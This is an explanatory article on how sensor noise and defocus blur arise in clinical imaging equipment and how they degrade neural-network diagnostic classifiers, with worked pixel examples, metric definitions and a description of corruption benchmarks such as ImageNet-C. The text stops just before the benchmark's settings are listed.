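# Gaussian Noise and Defocus Blur in Medical Imaging: How They Degrade Diagnostic Classifiers

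## What are noise and blur shifts, and why do they matter for a diagnostic classifier?

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that takes a medical image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and outputs a diagnosis or a probability for each possible diagnosis. Most current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Noise and blur are faults that can arise when a clinic records an image. A noisy image is grainy, typically because the sensor caught too little signal. A blurred image lacks sharp detail, for instance because the optics were out of focus. Both faults can change the classifier's output even though the patient's condition is the same, so a model that scores well on good images may do much worse on noisy or blurred ones.

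*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical diagnostic classifier. The network takes a wrist X-ray and outputs whether the scaphoid, a small bone on the thumb side of the wrist, is fractured. In a study of 11,838 X-rays, it detected 87.1% of the fractures and correctly classified 92.1% of the intact bones.

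### What a test score covers

Developers start with a collection of images labelled with the correct diagnosis, which comes from a biopsy, a panel of radiologists or another trusted source. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual way of splitting this collection into training, validation and test sets. The software uses the training set to fit the network's parameters. It runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers use the validation set during training to check that the network isn't merely memorising. They don't use the test set until training is over, and the score on it is the one they report in the abstract.

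That score is an estimate of accuracy on new images. If a classifier gets 92 of 100 test images right, its developers can expect roughly 92% accuracy on further images from the same source, give or take about five points due to chance. A bigger test set narrows that margin, but it doesn't show how well the classifier will do on images from a different source, just as a bigger poll of Ohio doesn't show how Oregon will vote. The estimate relies on the assumption that training images and future images are independent draws from one distribution. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that this assumption often fails in clinical practice because equipment, scanning protocols and patient groups vary from place to place and over time.

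Castro and colleagues point out that teams reuse the same test set across rounds of development, so information about it leaks into the model and the score becomes unrealistic. They add that once the model is in a clinic, the images arrive without labels, so a fall in accuracy is difficult, sometimes impossible, to measure.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift (or dataset shift) occurs when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of images X and diagnoses Y differs between the data used to develop the model and the data that come later. If the difference is unrestricted, performance can be arbitrarily poor, so the kind of difference matters. To classify these differences, Castro and colleagues add a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image is an imperfect measurement of it.

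| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z), the patients' anatomy | The training images came from young adults, and the clinic treats mostly older people |
| Prevalence | P(Y), how common the disease is | A model from a specialist hospital moves to general screening |
| Manifestation | P(Z given Y), how the disease appears in the body | Tumours have a different shape in a new patient group |
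| Annotation | P(Y given X), how people label the same image | Two hospitals use different grading scales |
| Acquisition | P(X given Z), how anatomy becomes an image | A new scanner, a noisy sensor, a lens out of focus |

Noise and blur belong in the acquisition row. They are acquisition corruptions, meaning faults that enter the image while the equipment is capturing it. They make the recording worse but don't change the anatomy or the diagnosis.

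A change of scanner is in the same row but is a different problem. A new scanner alters every image in roughly the same way, and the new images may be as good as the old ones or better. If a classifier does badly on them, it is probably because they are unfamiliar. Noise and blur also make images unfamiliar, but they destroy information too, so some of the resulting loss may be impossible for any model to recover. They can also affect one image in a session and not the next.

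Papers disagree about how to classify these shifts. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) treats acquisition shift as covariate shift, in which the images change but the probability of a diagnosis given an image, P(Y given X), stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats differences between imaging devices as conditional shift, in which P(X given Y) changes. The covariate label doesn't quite fit noise and blur, because they can also change P(Y given X). Among sharp images, a wrist X-ray with no visible crack almost certainly comes from a healthy bone, but among badly blurred ones it might well come from a broken bone whose crack has been smeared out. Blur therefore raises the probability of fracture given that same image, without changing any patient's diagnosis.

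The kind of shift matters because the remedies differ. If only prevalence has changed, a light rescaling of the output probabilities is often enough. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same fix can drastically worsen those probabilities when the images have changed. They also found that acquisition shifts are easy to miss from a classifier's outputs alone. With 250 mammography exams, a statistical test on the outputs detected a changed mix of scanners in only 25% of trials, while nearly all the tests that compared image features detected it in at least 80%. Those were scanner changes, not noise or blur, so the result is only suggestive here, but it does mean that a clinic can't rely on unusual outputs to warn of a shift.

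A label that comes from a biopsy stays correct when the image is blurred, because the biopsy result doesn't depend on the image. But if the label is a radiologist's reading of the image, the same radiologist might have given a different answer for a blurred copy. Researchers who add noise or blur to existing images normally keep the original label in both cases.

The shifts described so far, such as sensor noise and poor focus, happen by accident or circumstance. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that someone computes to make a particular model err. Researchers test the two separately because only adversarial perturbations are aimed at a model's weak points.

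Much of the evidence on noise and blur comes from simulation. Researchers add non-malicious image faults, called common corruptions, to good test images by a fixed recipe, usually at several strengths. They then compare accuracy on the altered images with clean accuracy, the accuracy on the unaltered ones. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) adapts recipes of this kind from general computer vision, and *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tests Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur alongside faults such as JPEG compression.

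### Noise and blur on a row of pixels

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and many programs divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A noise strength of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale equals 25.5 "grey levels", the units of the 0-to-255 scale, so readers cannot tell how strong the noise is unless a paper states its scale.

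Medical equipment often records more than 8 bits per pixel. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture* (Lin, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used wrist X-rays with 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels. Software rescaled each image so that its darkest value became 0 and its brightest became 255. The researchers then added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 6 grey levels, or about 0.004 to 0.024 on a 0-to-1 scale. Because the rescaling differs from image to image, one grey level can represent different amounts of X-ray signal in different images.

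Gaussian noise adds a separate random amount to each pixel:

x' = x + ση

Here x is the pixel's old value, x' is its new one, and η is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ sets the strength of the noise. About two thirds of pixels change by less than σ, and about one in twenty changes by more than 2σ. Software usually sets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

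Blur is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The set of weights is the kernel. For a single row,

x'ᵢ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₋ₖ

where the weights w add up to 1, so that overall brightness stays the same.

Suppose a row of seven pixels crosses a bone of brightness 150 with a thin dark crack in the middle. The random draws η for these pixels are 0.4, −1.2, 0.7, 0.3, −0.5, 1.6 and −0.9.

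| Version | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 150, 150, 150, 90, 150, 150, 150 |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 154, 138, 157, 93, 145, 166, 141 |
| Noise, σ = 30, same draws | 162, 114, 171, 99, 135, 198, 123 |
| Blur, weights ¼, ½, ¼ | 150, 150, 135, 120, 135, 150, 150 |
| Blur, weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 150, 150, 130, 130, 130, 150, 150 |

At σ = 10, the crack is still clearly the darkest pixel. At σ = 30, the noise has lowered one pixel of intact bone to 114, and the crack, at 99, barely stands out from it.

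With weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the crack pixel becomes ¼ × 150 + ½ × 90 + ¼ × 150 = 120. The blur widens the crack from one pixel to three and reduces its maximum contrast with the bone from 60 levels to 30. The differences across the three pixels still add up to 60 levels (15 + 30 + 15).

Gaussian blur uses weights that fall away from the centre in a bell curve, and ¼, ½, ¼ is a crude version of it. Defocus blur spreads each point of the scene into a small disc, so its kernel is roughly flat and stops abruptly at the rim. The closest equivalent in a single row is equal weights of one third, which turn the crack into a shallow trough with no single darkest pixel. Researchers often use Gaussian blur as a stand-in for defocus blur, which is similar but not identical.

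The literature uses σ for both noise and blur. For noise, σ is measured in grey levels. For Gaussian blur, it is the width of the bell curve in pixels, so its effect depends on how many pixels the crack or lesion covers. Noise with a σ of 2 adds very faint grain, while blur with a σ of 2 seriously smears a hairline crack.

### How researchers score the classifier and the image

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a consortium's guide to choosing performance measures, gives an example of why a single performance measure is rarely enough. Out of 10,111 cases, 11 have the disease. The classifier flags 10 of those 11, along with 100 healthy cases.

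Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, here 99.0%. A model that labeled everyone healthy would get 99.9%, so accuracy means little when a disease is rare. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, here 10 of 11, or 91%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 99%. Balanced accuracy averages the share correct in each class, so that rare classes count equally. It is 95% for this classifier and 50% for the model that labels everyone healthy. Precision can be low even when balanced accuracy is this high. It is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, here 10 of 110, or 9%. In breast cancer screening, that would make more than nine in ten biopsies unnecessary.

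Plain accuracy also changes when the proportion of sick patients changes, yet *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) finds it among the most frequently used measures in the field. Balanced accuracy is safer for comparing datasets. Within one test set, the problem mostly goes away because the noisy copies show the same patients as the clean originals, so a drop in plain accuracy does reflect damage from the noise.

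Most classifiers output a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't depend on that choice. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scaphoid network of Yoon and colleagues reached 0.955. However, the AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so it can miss some effects of blur. If blur raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but many healthy patients' scores could cross the threshold and cause false alarms.

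Two other metrics measure how close an altered image is to its original, rather than how well the classifier performs. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE) in decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared pixel error. A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

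Neither is a reliable guide to diagnostic harm. *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation* reports that both underestimate blurring, and the row of pixels suggests why. If the row is extended to 70 pixels, all sound bone except for the one crack, noise with σ = 10 gives a PSNR of about 28 decibels because it disturbs every pixel. Blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ gives a better score, about 35 decibels, because it alters only three pixels, but those are the three that show the crack.

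Most of the remaining questions a clinic would have are empirical. How do noise and blur arise in real equipment, and how closely do simulations reproduce them? How much accuracy do classifiers lose, why do they lose it, and would a doctor reading the same image make the same mistakes? Do large pretrained models hold up better, and does a model that copes with noise also cope with an adversarial attack? Can training recover the lost accuracy, does failure on simulated blur predict failure on real patients' images, and what should a clinic do when a poor image comes in?

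## Where do sensor noise and focus blur come from in clinical imaging?

An X-ray detector or a camera builds an image by counting photons, the particles that make up X-rays and visible light. Photons arrive at random, so two exposures of the same wrist at the same settings give pixel counts that differ slightly. This variation, called shot noise, comes from the radiation itself, so even a perfect detector would record it.

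### Shot noise

Suppose that N photons reach a pixel on average during one exposure. Divide the exposure into m intervals, so short that at most one photon arrives in each, with probability p = N/m. The total count then behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin, and its variance is

mp(1 − p) = N(1 − N/m)

As the intervals get shorter, N/m shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches N. In this limit, the distribution is Poisson. Its standard deviation is √N, so the noise as a fraction of the signal is √N/N, or 1/√N.

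A pixel that counts 10,000 photons on average therefore has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. A pixel that counts 100 has a standard deviation of 10, or 10%. Whether a faint crack stands out depends on this relative noise, which is higher in the darker pixel even though its absolute noise is lower. Sakhatskyi, Bartosh and colleagues (2025) express the same limit in *Characterizing Emerging Detector Materials for Low‐Dose X‐Ray Imaging* as a minimum of 100 photons per pixel for a signal ten times as large as the noise.

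In X-ray imaging, the number of photons, N, is proportional to the radiation dose, and the relative noise is 1/√N. Halving the dose therefore raises the relative noise by about 41%, and halving the noise requires four times the dose. Because radiation carries a health risk, clinics deliberately accept some noise and aim for the lowest dose that still gives a readable image.

Photons that pass through the detector don't contribute to the image. Computed radiography, for example, is an X-ray system that stores the image in a phosphor plate until a laser reads it out. *Storage Phosphors for Medical Imaging* reports that some of these plates absorb as little as 25–30% of the X-rays that hit them. If 10,000 photons arrive and the plate absorbs 2,500, the relative noise is 2%, compared with 1% if it had absorbed them all. Two clinics with different detectors can therefore give patients the same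 dose and get images with quite different amounts of noise.

### Read noise and the Gaussian approximation

The electronics that amplify and digitise the signal add an error of their own, called read noise. It is about the same size in bright and dark pixels. When two sources of noise are independent, their variances add up, so the total for a pixel with signal S is

variance = aS + b

The term aS is the shot noise and b is the read noise. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) uses this formula for camera sensors, where a and b depend on the sensor and its sensitivity setting. Sakhatskyi and colleagues use the same form for X-ray detectors. They define the noise-equivalent dose as the dose at which the two terms are equal. Quieter electronics would improve the image a lot at doses well below this level, but would hardly matter at doses well above it.

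For a sensor with read noise equivalent to 5 photons, the numbers are as follows.

| Mean photon count | Shot noise | Read noise | Total noise | Total as share of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 100.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 11.2 | 11% |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 28% |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5.4 | 135% |

The Gaussian noise added in most simulations has a symmetric distribution and the same σ everywhere, whereas shot noise follows a skewed Poisson distribution and grows with the signal.

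The Gaussian shape is rarely a problem, because the Poisson distribution is close to a bell curve above a few dozen photons per pixel. The constant σ is more questionable, because one image can contain pixels with 100 photons and pixels with 10,000, and their standard deviations differ by a factor of ten. A single σ is reasonable when read noise dominates, or when brightness varies little across the part of the image that matters. Otherwise it puts too much noise in the dark areas, too little in the bright ones, or both. Letting the variance increase with the signal S, as aS + b, fixes most of this.

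In X-ray imaging, few photons get through dense bone, but the display is usually inverted so that bone looks white. The software also typically takes the logarithm of the photon count N, and this logarithm has a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The noise is therefore strongest in the white parts of the image, whereas in an ordinary photograph the grain is most visible in the shadows. The uniform noise that Lin and colleagues added to their wrist X-rays doesn't reproduce this pattern.

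Real noise isn't always independent from pixel to pixel. *Quantitative evaluation of a deep learning‐based noise reduction algorithm in digital radiography* lists three sources of noise in flat-panel X-ray detectors: photon statistics, readout electronics, and structural noise from unevenness in the panel. The structural noise repeats from image to image, so manufacturers can calibrate much of it away. In most colour cameras, each pixel measures only one colour and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which spreads one pixel's error over several.

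### MRI, ultrasound, OCT and CT

For some scanners, the Gaussian model is wrong in a more basic way. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measures radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in the body. Each measurement is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part, and heat in the patient and the equipment adds Gaussian noise to both. *MRI at low field* explains that the noise stays Gaussian when the software turns these measurements into an image, because that step is linear. But doctors usually look at the magnitude of each complex value, and taking the magnitude is not linear. For a true signal A, the pixel becomes

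M = √((A + σε₁)² + (σε₂)²)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, use this formula to simulate MRI noise. The values of M follow a Rician distribution.

M can't be negative, so noise in dark regions doesn't average out to zero. With σ = 10 grey levels, a true signal of 0 gives an average pixel value of 12.5, a signal of 10 gives 15.5, and a signal of 100 gives 100.5. Empty air therefore looks dark grey, and a difference of 10 levels between two very dark regions shrinks to 3. With ordinary Gaussian noise, the average pixel values would equal the true signals unless software clipped the negative values.

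How closely Rician noise resembles Gaussian noise depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). *MRI at low field* says the two distributions diverge at an SNR of about 2, while *Denoising diffusion MRI* treats them as interchangeable only above 3. The SNR of ordinary tissue is often well above both thresholds. In *Multidimensional MRI Reveals Cellular‐Scale Microstructural Phenotypes in Human Brain Aging*, the median SNR in 28 brain regions ranged from 8.7 to 27.0 even in the weakest measurement. Gaussian noise is therefore a decent approximation inside the brain, but a bad one in the background. The exceptions are scanners with weak magnets, which produce less signal, and diffusion MRI, which detects the movement of water by how much signal is lost. *Denoising diffusion MRI* adds that modern diffusion protocols can have a higher noise floor than the Rician formula predicts.

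Ultrasound images have a grainy texture called speckle, which is caused by interfering echoes rather than a shortage of signal. As *Blind Source Parameters for Performance Evaluation of Despeckling Filters* describes, tissue contains many structures much smaller than the wavelength of the sound, and each scatters an echo. Echoes that arrive in step add up to a bright spot, and those that arrive out of step cancel and leave a dark one. Each grain is about as large as the smallest detail the machine can resolve, so neighbouring pixels share the same error. The noise is also multiplicative, meaning it scales with the signal.

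Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which makes cross-sectional images of the retina and other tissue from reflected light, has speckle for the same reason. Silva, Andrade De Jesus and colleagues (2022) report in *Signal-carrying speckle in optical coherence tomography* that the amplitude of fully developed speckle follows a Rayleigh distribution, whose standard deviation is always 52% of its mean. With enough photons, shot noise falls to 1% of the mean, but speckle stays at 52% even with a brighter beam. Repeating the exposure doesn't reduce speckle either if nothing has moved, because the same scatterers produce the same pattern.

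Ultrasound machines usually display the logarithm of the echo, which turns speckle from multiplicative noise into additive noise. Much like Gaussian noise, fully developed speckle then has the same standard deviation at any brightness, about 5.6 decibels, or 24 grey levels on a display that covers 60 decibels. But its grain is coarser and its distribution is skewed.

It is also debatable whether speckle counts as noise. Silva and colleagues reviewed 40 studies that extract information from it. In one, the statistics of speckle in the cornea differed between age groups, apparently because older corneas are stiffer. A filter that removes speckle might therefore remove information that a classifier could use, although Silva and colleagues consider this research to be at an early stage.

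Computed tomography (CT) starts with X-ray photon counts, and reconstructing an image from them changes the noise. The scanner measures X-rays from many angles around the patient. In the traditional method, filtered back projection, software sharpens each measurement with a filter and spreads it back along the path of the X-rays. Each pixel is a weighted sum of many measurements, and adjacent pixels share most of them, so their errors are correlated. The noise therefore looks like blotches or streaks rather than independent dots.

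The size of the blotches depends on the reconstruction settings. *Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT* measured the average spatial frequency of the noise, where a higher number means finer grain. It was about 0.48 cycles per millimetre with a filter meant for lungs and 0.68 with one meant for bone. Strong iterative reconstruction, which refines the image in repeated steps, reduced the noise in the lung images by a factor of about 2.4. It also lowered the average frequency to about 0.39, so the remaining noise was coarser. Coarse blotches are arguably worse than fine grain of the same strength for finding small nodules.

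Neural networks now do part of the reconstruction in many scanners, and they can make images less sharp when photons are scarce. Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026), in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, scanned a test object at 12 doses, from about 0.7 to 20 milligray, on a Canon and a GE HealthCare scanner. As the dose fell, Canon's software removed a larger share of the noise, but the images became substantially less sharp and the remaining noise coarser. GE's software removed less noise and kept the sharpness roughly stable. A classifier can therefore receive grainier low-dose images from one manufacturer's scanner and smoother but blurrier ones from another's.

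### The geometry of defocus

A lens gathers light from each point of the scene and bends it into a cone that narrows to a tip. A sensor at the tip records the point as a point, but a sensor a distance δ in front of the tip or behind it crosses a wider part of the cone and records a disc.

Call the diameter of the lens opening D and the distance from the lens to the tip v. By similar triangles, the diameter of the disc is δD/v. For a distant subject, v is the focal length of the lens, and the focal length divided by D is the f-number F, so

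disc diameter = δ/F

Strasburger, Bach and Heinrich (2018), in *Blur Unblurred*, derive the same relation for the human eye, with the pupil as the opening. With a focus error of 0.05 mm at f/2.8, the blur disc is 0.05/2.8 = 0.018 mm (18 µm) wide, or about five pixels on a sensor with 3.5 µm pixels.

Narrowing the opening to f/8 reduces the disc to about 6 µm, but it also admits only about an eighth of the light, so the relative shot noise nearly triples. In general, the disc shrinks in proportion to 1/F while the relative shot noise grows in proportion to F, so at a fixed exposure time and light level, reducing one increases the other. Avoiding this tradeoff requires more light or a longer exposure, and a longer exposure brings motion blur.

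Close-up devices are much more sensitive to changes in subject distance than ordinary cameras. If the image on the sensor is m times the size of the subject, moving the subject a small distance shifts the point where its light comes into focus by about m² times that distance. At one tenth of life size, a 1 mm movement shifts this point by 0.01 mm, and the blur at f/2.8 is about one pixel wide. At life size, the same movement produces a blur about 50 pixels wide.

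### A disc compared with a Gaussian

Gaussian blur only approximates defocus. A standard way to compare the two is to blur a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes with each and measure how much contrast remains. The fineness of the stripes is their spatial frequency ν, in cycles per pixel. At 0.2 cycles per pixel, one light stripe and one dark stripe together span five pixels.

Blurring with a disc of radius R multiplies the contrast at spatial frequency ν by 2J₁(2πRν)/(2πRν), where J₁ is a Bessel function, which oscillates around zero and decays slowly. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−2π²σ²ν²), which never reaches zero. For a fair comparison, the two kernels should have the same variance. The variance of a disc along any one direction is R²/4, so a disc of radius 3 pixels matches a Gaussian with σ = 1.5 pixels.

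| Cycles per pixel | Width of one light-dark cycle (pixels) | Contrast left by the disc | Contrast left by the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 62% | 64% |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 28% | 37% |
| 0.203 | 4.9 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | −13% | 4% |

J₁ first crosses zero at 3.83, which for a disc of radius 3 pixels corresponds to 3.83/(2π × 3) = 0.203 cycles per pixel. Stripes at that frequency blur to flat grey because the light and dark parts under the disc cancel exactly, wherever it is centred. The Gaussian leaves 16% of their contrast.

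The minus sign in the last row means the stripes reappear with light and dark swapped. Strasburger and colleagues call this spurious resolution and note that Gaussian blur can't produce it. They also blurred letters with a disc as wide as the letters were tall, and the results looked quite unlike the originals. In a defocused photograph of a mole, some of the fine pigment network could in principle also appear with light and dark swapped.

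Adjusting the width of the Gaussian doesn't solve the problem. *Creating correct blur and its effect on accommodation* finds that the Gaussian closest in shape to a disc has a σ of 0.55 times the disc's radius, or 1.65 pixels here. A Gaussian of that width would still leave 11% of the contrast at the frequency where the disc leaves none. The choice between a disc and a Gaussian hardly matters for coarse features, as the first two rows of the table show, but it does matter for features a few pixels wide.

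The disc is also a simplification, because it ignores diffraction (the spreading of light as it passes through an opening) and lens imperfections. Strasburger and colleagues warn that when the focus error is small, these effects dominate and the true kernel looks nothing like a disc.

### Defocus in clinical devices

Pathology slide scanners are the most prone to focus error because they photograph thin slices of tissue at high magnification. In *Assessing microscope image focus quality with deep learning*, Yang, Berndl and colleagues (2018) simulated a fairly typical microscope and found that every 2 µm of focus error widened the blur by about three pixels. Tissue on a slide can easily vary in height by 2 µm. They add that autofocus systems usually lock on to a reference depth that only roughly matches the correct focus.

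Focusing separately on every spot of a slide would take a scanner too long. Scanners usually focus at a limited set of points and extrapolate the height of the tissue in between, as *An Automated Blur Detection Method for Histological Whole Slide Imaging* describes. Each point took 2.8 seconds on the scanner in that paper, so twenty would add almost a minute per slide. With too few points, the extrapolated height is wrong in places, and those areas come out blurred. Air bubbles, tissue folds and excess mounting medium (the glue under the cover glass) make this worse.

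Fundus cameras photograph the retina through the pupil, so the patient's eye is part of the optics. If the patient is short-sighted and the operator doesn't correct for it, the image is out of focus. Strasburger and colleagues give the size of the blur disc as 0.057 degrees per millimetre of pupil per dioptre of focus error, and the same geometry applies to light coming out of the eye. With an effective opening of 2 mm and an error of one dioptre, the disc is 0.11 degrees wide, or five pixels on a camera that spreads 45 degrees of the retina over 2,000 pixels.

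A small pupil degrades retinal photographs mainly by limiting light, which makes them dark and noisy and can leave shadows at the edges, though it can also reduce defocus, as a high f-number does. Cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, makes the photographs hazy, but Strasburger and colleagues point out that it scatters light over wide angles, which neither a disc nor a narrow Gaussian describes.

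A dermatoscope is a handheld magnifier with its own light for examining skin. Many models have a glass plate that rests on the skin and keeps the distance fixed. Blur appears when the operator tilts or lifts the device, when a raised mole extends out of the plane of focus, or when an attached phone camera focuses on a hair. Endoscopes, the flexible cameras that doctors pass into the gut or airways, usually have a small opening and a fixed focus that covers a wide range of distances. They go out of focus when the tip gets very close to the wall, and fluid on the lens or quick movement also blurs the image. Noise is worse in distant tissue because the lamp is on the tip. Tissue twice as far away receives a quarter of the light, which doubles its shot noise relative to the signal.

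### Blur in radiography, CT and MRI

Some of the blur in clinical X-ray images arises because the X-rays come from a spot on a metal target rather than a single point, so every edge casts a slightly soft shadow. This isn't defocus, because the machines have no lens. The width of the soft zone is the size of the spot times the distance from the body part to the detector, divided by the distance from the spot to the body part. With a 1 mm spot 100 cm from the body part and the detector 10 cm behind it, the zone is 0.1 mm wide. A wrist lying flat on the detector has almost no soft zone because it is so close to the detector.

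Many detectors convert X-rays to visible light in a layer called a scintillator, and the light spreads sideways before the sensor records it. A thinner layer gives a sharper image but absorbs fewer X-rays, so the image is noisier. Sakhatskyi and colleagues criticise developers of new scintillators for advertising the sharpness of thin layers while ignoring their poor absorption.

Movement is often a bigger problem than sensor noise or focus blur. A body part moving at 10 mm per second during a 50-millisecond exposure smears over 0.5 mm, and only along the direction of movement.

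The size of the X-ray source also blurs CT images. *Application of Deep Learning Algorithm–Based Image Reconstruction* notes that filtered back projection assumes a point-like source, which no scanner has. Breathing and heartbeat add blur and streaks. Much of a CT image's sharpness depends on software settings, which can produce a sharp, noisy image or a smoother, softer one from the same scan.

In MRI, the scanner measures spatial frequencies directly, from coarse to fine, and stops at some limit. Stopping early saves time but leaves out the finest detail and produces ripples beside sharp edges, called Gibbs ringing. A scan can take minutes, and if the patient moves during it, the image can show blur or ghosts, which are faint, displaced copies of the anatomy. Mielcarz and colleagues say that motion affects a substantial fraction of clinical scans, sometimes so badly that staff have to repeat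 them.

### How often images are out of focus

The best counts come from pathology, and they vary widely. In *Digital Pathology Implementation in Private Practice* (2022), Montezuma, Monteiro and colleagues report that staff at a laboratory in Portugal inspected 2,963 scanned slides and found faults in 545 (18.4%). In 440 of these, the fault was only a small out-of-focus area that probably wouldn't affect the diagnosis. The other 105 (3.5% of all slides) had more serious faults, and 70 of those slides already had bubbles, folds or similar problems before scanning.

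Iwuajoku, Ekici and colleagues (2025), in *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology*, counted pathologists' complaints about scanned slides at a hospital in Munich. In one month, the department scanned 20,635 slides, and pathologists reported 29 of them (0.14%) as too poor to use without a rescan. They also asked for the original glass slide 18 times, 10 of them because the scan was out of focus.

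The first of these rates is more than a hundred times the second, although both laboratories used the same model of scanner. Munich may have prepared its slides better, and its staff had already checked about a tenth of the scans and redone the blurred ones. But most of the gap probably arises because the first laboratory counted every flaw and Munich counted only the intolerable ones. The higher rate could be the relevant one for a classifier, because a pathologist can ignore a small blurred patch, while software that analyses a slide piece by piece will process that patch like any other.

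An early trial, *Validation of diagnostic accuracy using digital slides in routine histopathology*, found important areas out of focus in 42 of 1,621 slides (2.6%). *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* cites a failure rate of 1.19% among more than two million slides at one large centre, mostly from machine errors such as skipped tissue, but cautions that it is unclear what counted as a failure. European guidance in *Best Practice Recommendations for the Implementation of a Digital Pathology Workflow* suggests that about 10% of routine slides could have scanning problems of some kind.

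Bawankar, Shanbhag and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity and specificity of automated analysis of single-field non-mydriatic fundus photographs*, tested a handheld retinal camera in India without using drops to widen the pupils. The software couldn't read 44 of 1,128 images, or 3.9%. They put the share of unusable images from earlier cameras of this type at 5–25%. A screening programme should probably expect a higher figure than 3.9%, because the study excluded people with extremely small pupils or clouded eyes and had everyone sit in the dark for at least two minutes first. The 3.9% also covers all causes of unreadable images, including darkness as well as blur.

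Comparable counts of noisy images are harder to find because no natural cut-off separates noisy images from acceptable ones. In X-ray imaging, staff also choose the dose, so a grainy image may be an expected result of the protocol.

The table below pairs each kind of equipment with its typical faults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar set in *RobustMedSAM*, with photon noise for X-ray and CT, Rician noise for MRI, speckle for ultrasound and OCT, and motion blur for endoscopy.

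| Modality | Main noise | Main blur | Common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography | Shot noise, plus read noise at very low doses | Motion, soft shadows, light spread in the detector | Low dose, large patient, movement |
| CT | Correlated noise that starts as shot noise | Motion, smoothing by the software | Low dose, breathing, choice of reconstruction |
| MRI | Rician | Motion, missing fine detail | Weak signal, long scan, shortened scan |
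| Ultrasound | Speckle | Wide beam away from the focal depth | Scattering in tissue, wrong depth setting |
| OCT | Speckle | Defocus, motion | Scattering in tissue, eye movement |
| Slide scanner | Shot noise, usually slight | Defocus in patches | Too few focus points, uneven tissue, bubbles |
| Fundus camera | Shot and read noise | Defocus, haze | Small pupil, uncorrected short sight, cataract |
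| Dermatoscope | Shot noise, usually slight | Defocus, motion | Handheld use, raised lesions |
| Endoscope | Shot and read noise in distant areas | Motion, defocus at close range | Weak light, moving tip, fluid on the lens |

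## How do benchmarks simulate noise and blur on medical images?

Researchers can add noise or blur to medical images in software, which gives them a matching pair of images for every patient, one with the fault and one without. Imaging every patient twice would be the most direct way to measure the fault's effect on a classifier, but it is seldom practical, and with X-rays or CT it would expose patients to extra radiation. Results from the software method depend on how well it imitates the fault and how strong researchers make it.

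### ImageNet-C

Most tests of this kind follow the design of ImageNet-C, a benchmark made from everyday photographs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital faults (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted copies.

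Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They provide four extra corruptions for tuning models, one per group. Gaussian blur is the extra one for the blur group, so it doesn't count towards the main ImageNet-C score, whereas defocus blur does.

They define corruption robustness as an average:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

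Here f is the classifier, x is a random test image, c(x) is its corrupted copy and y is the correct label. In principle, each corruption counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the real world, but ImageNet-C gives all 15 the same weight, so its score is not a forecast of accuracy in a particular place.

The benchmark's code specifies the exact strengths. YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, contains a copy adapted to several image sizes. These are its settings for images more than 64 pixels wide.

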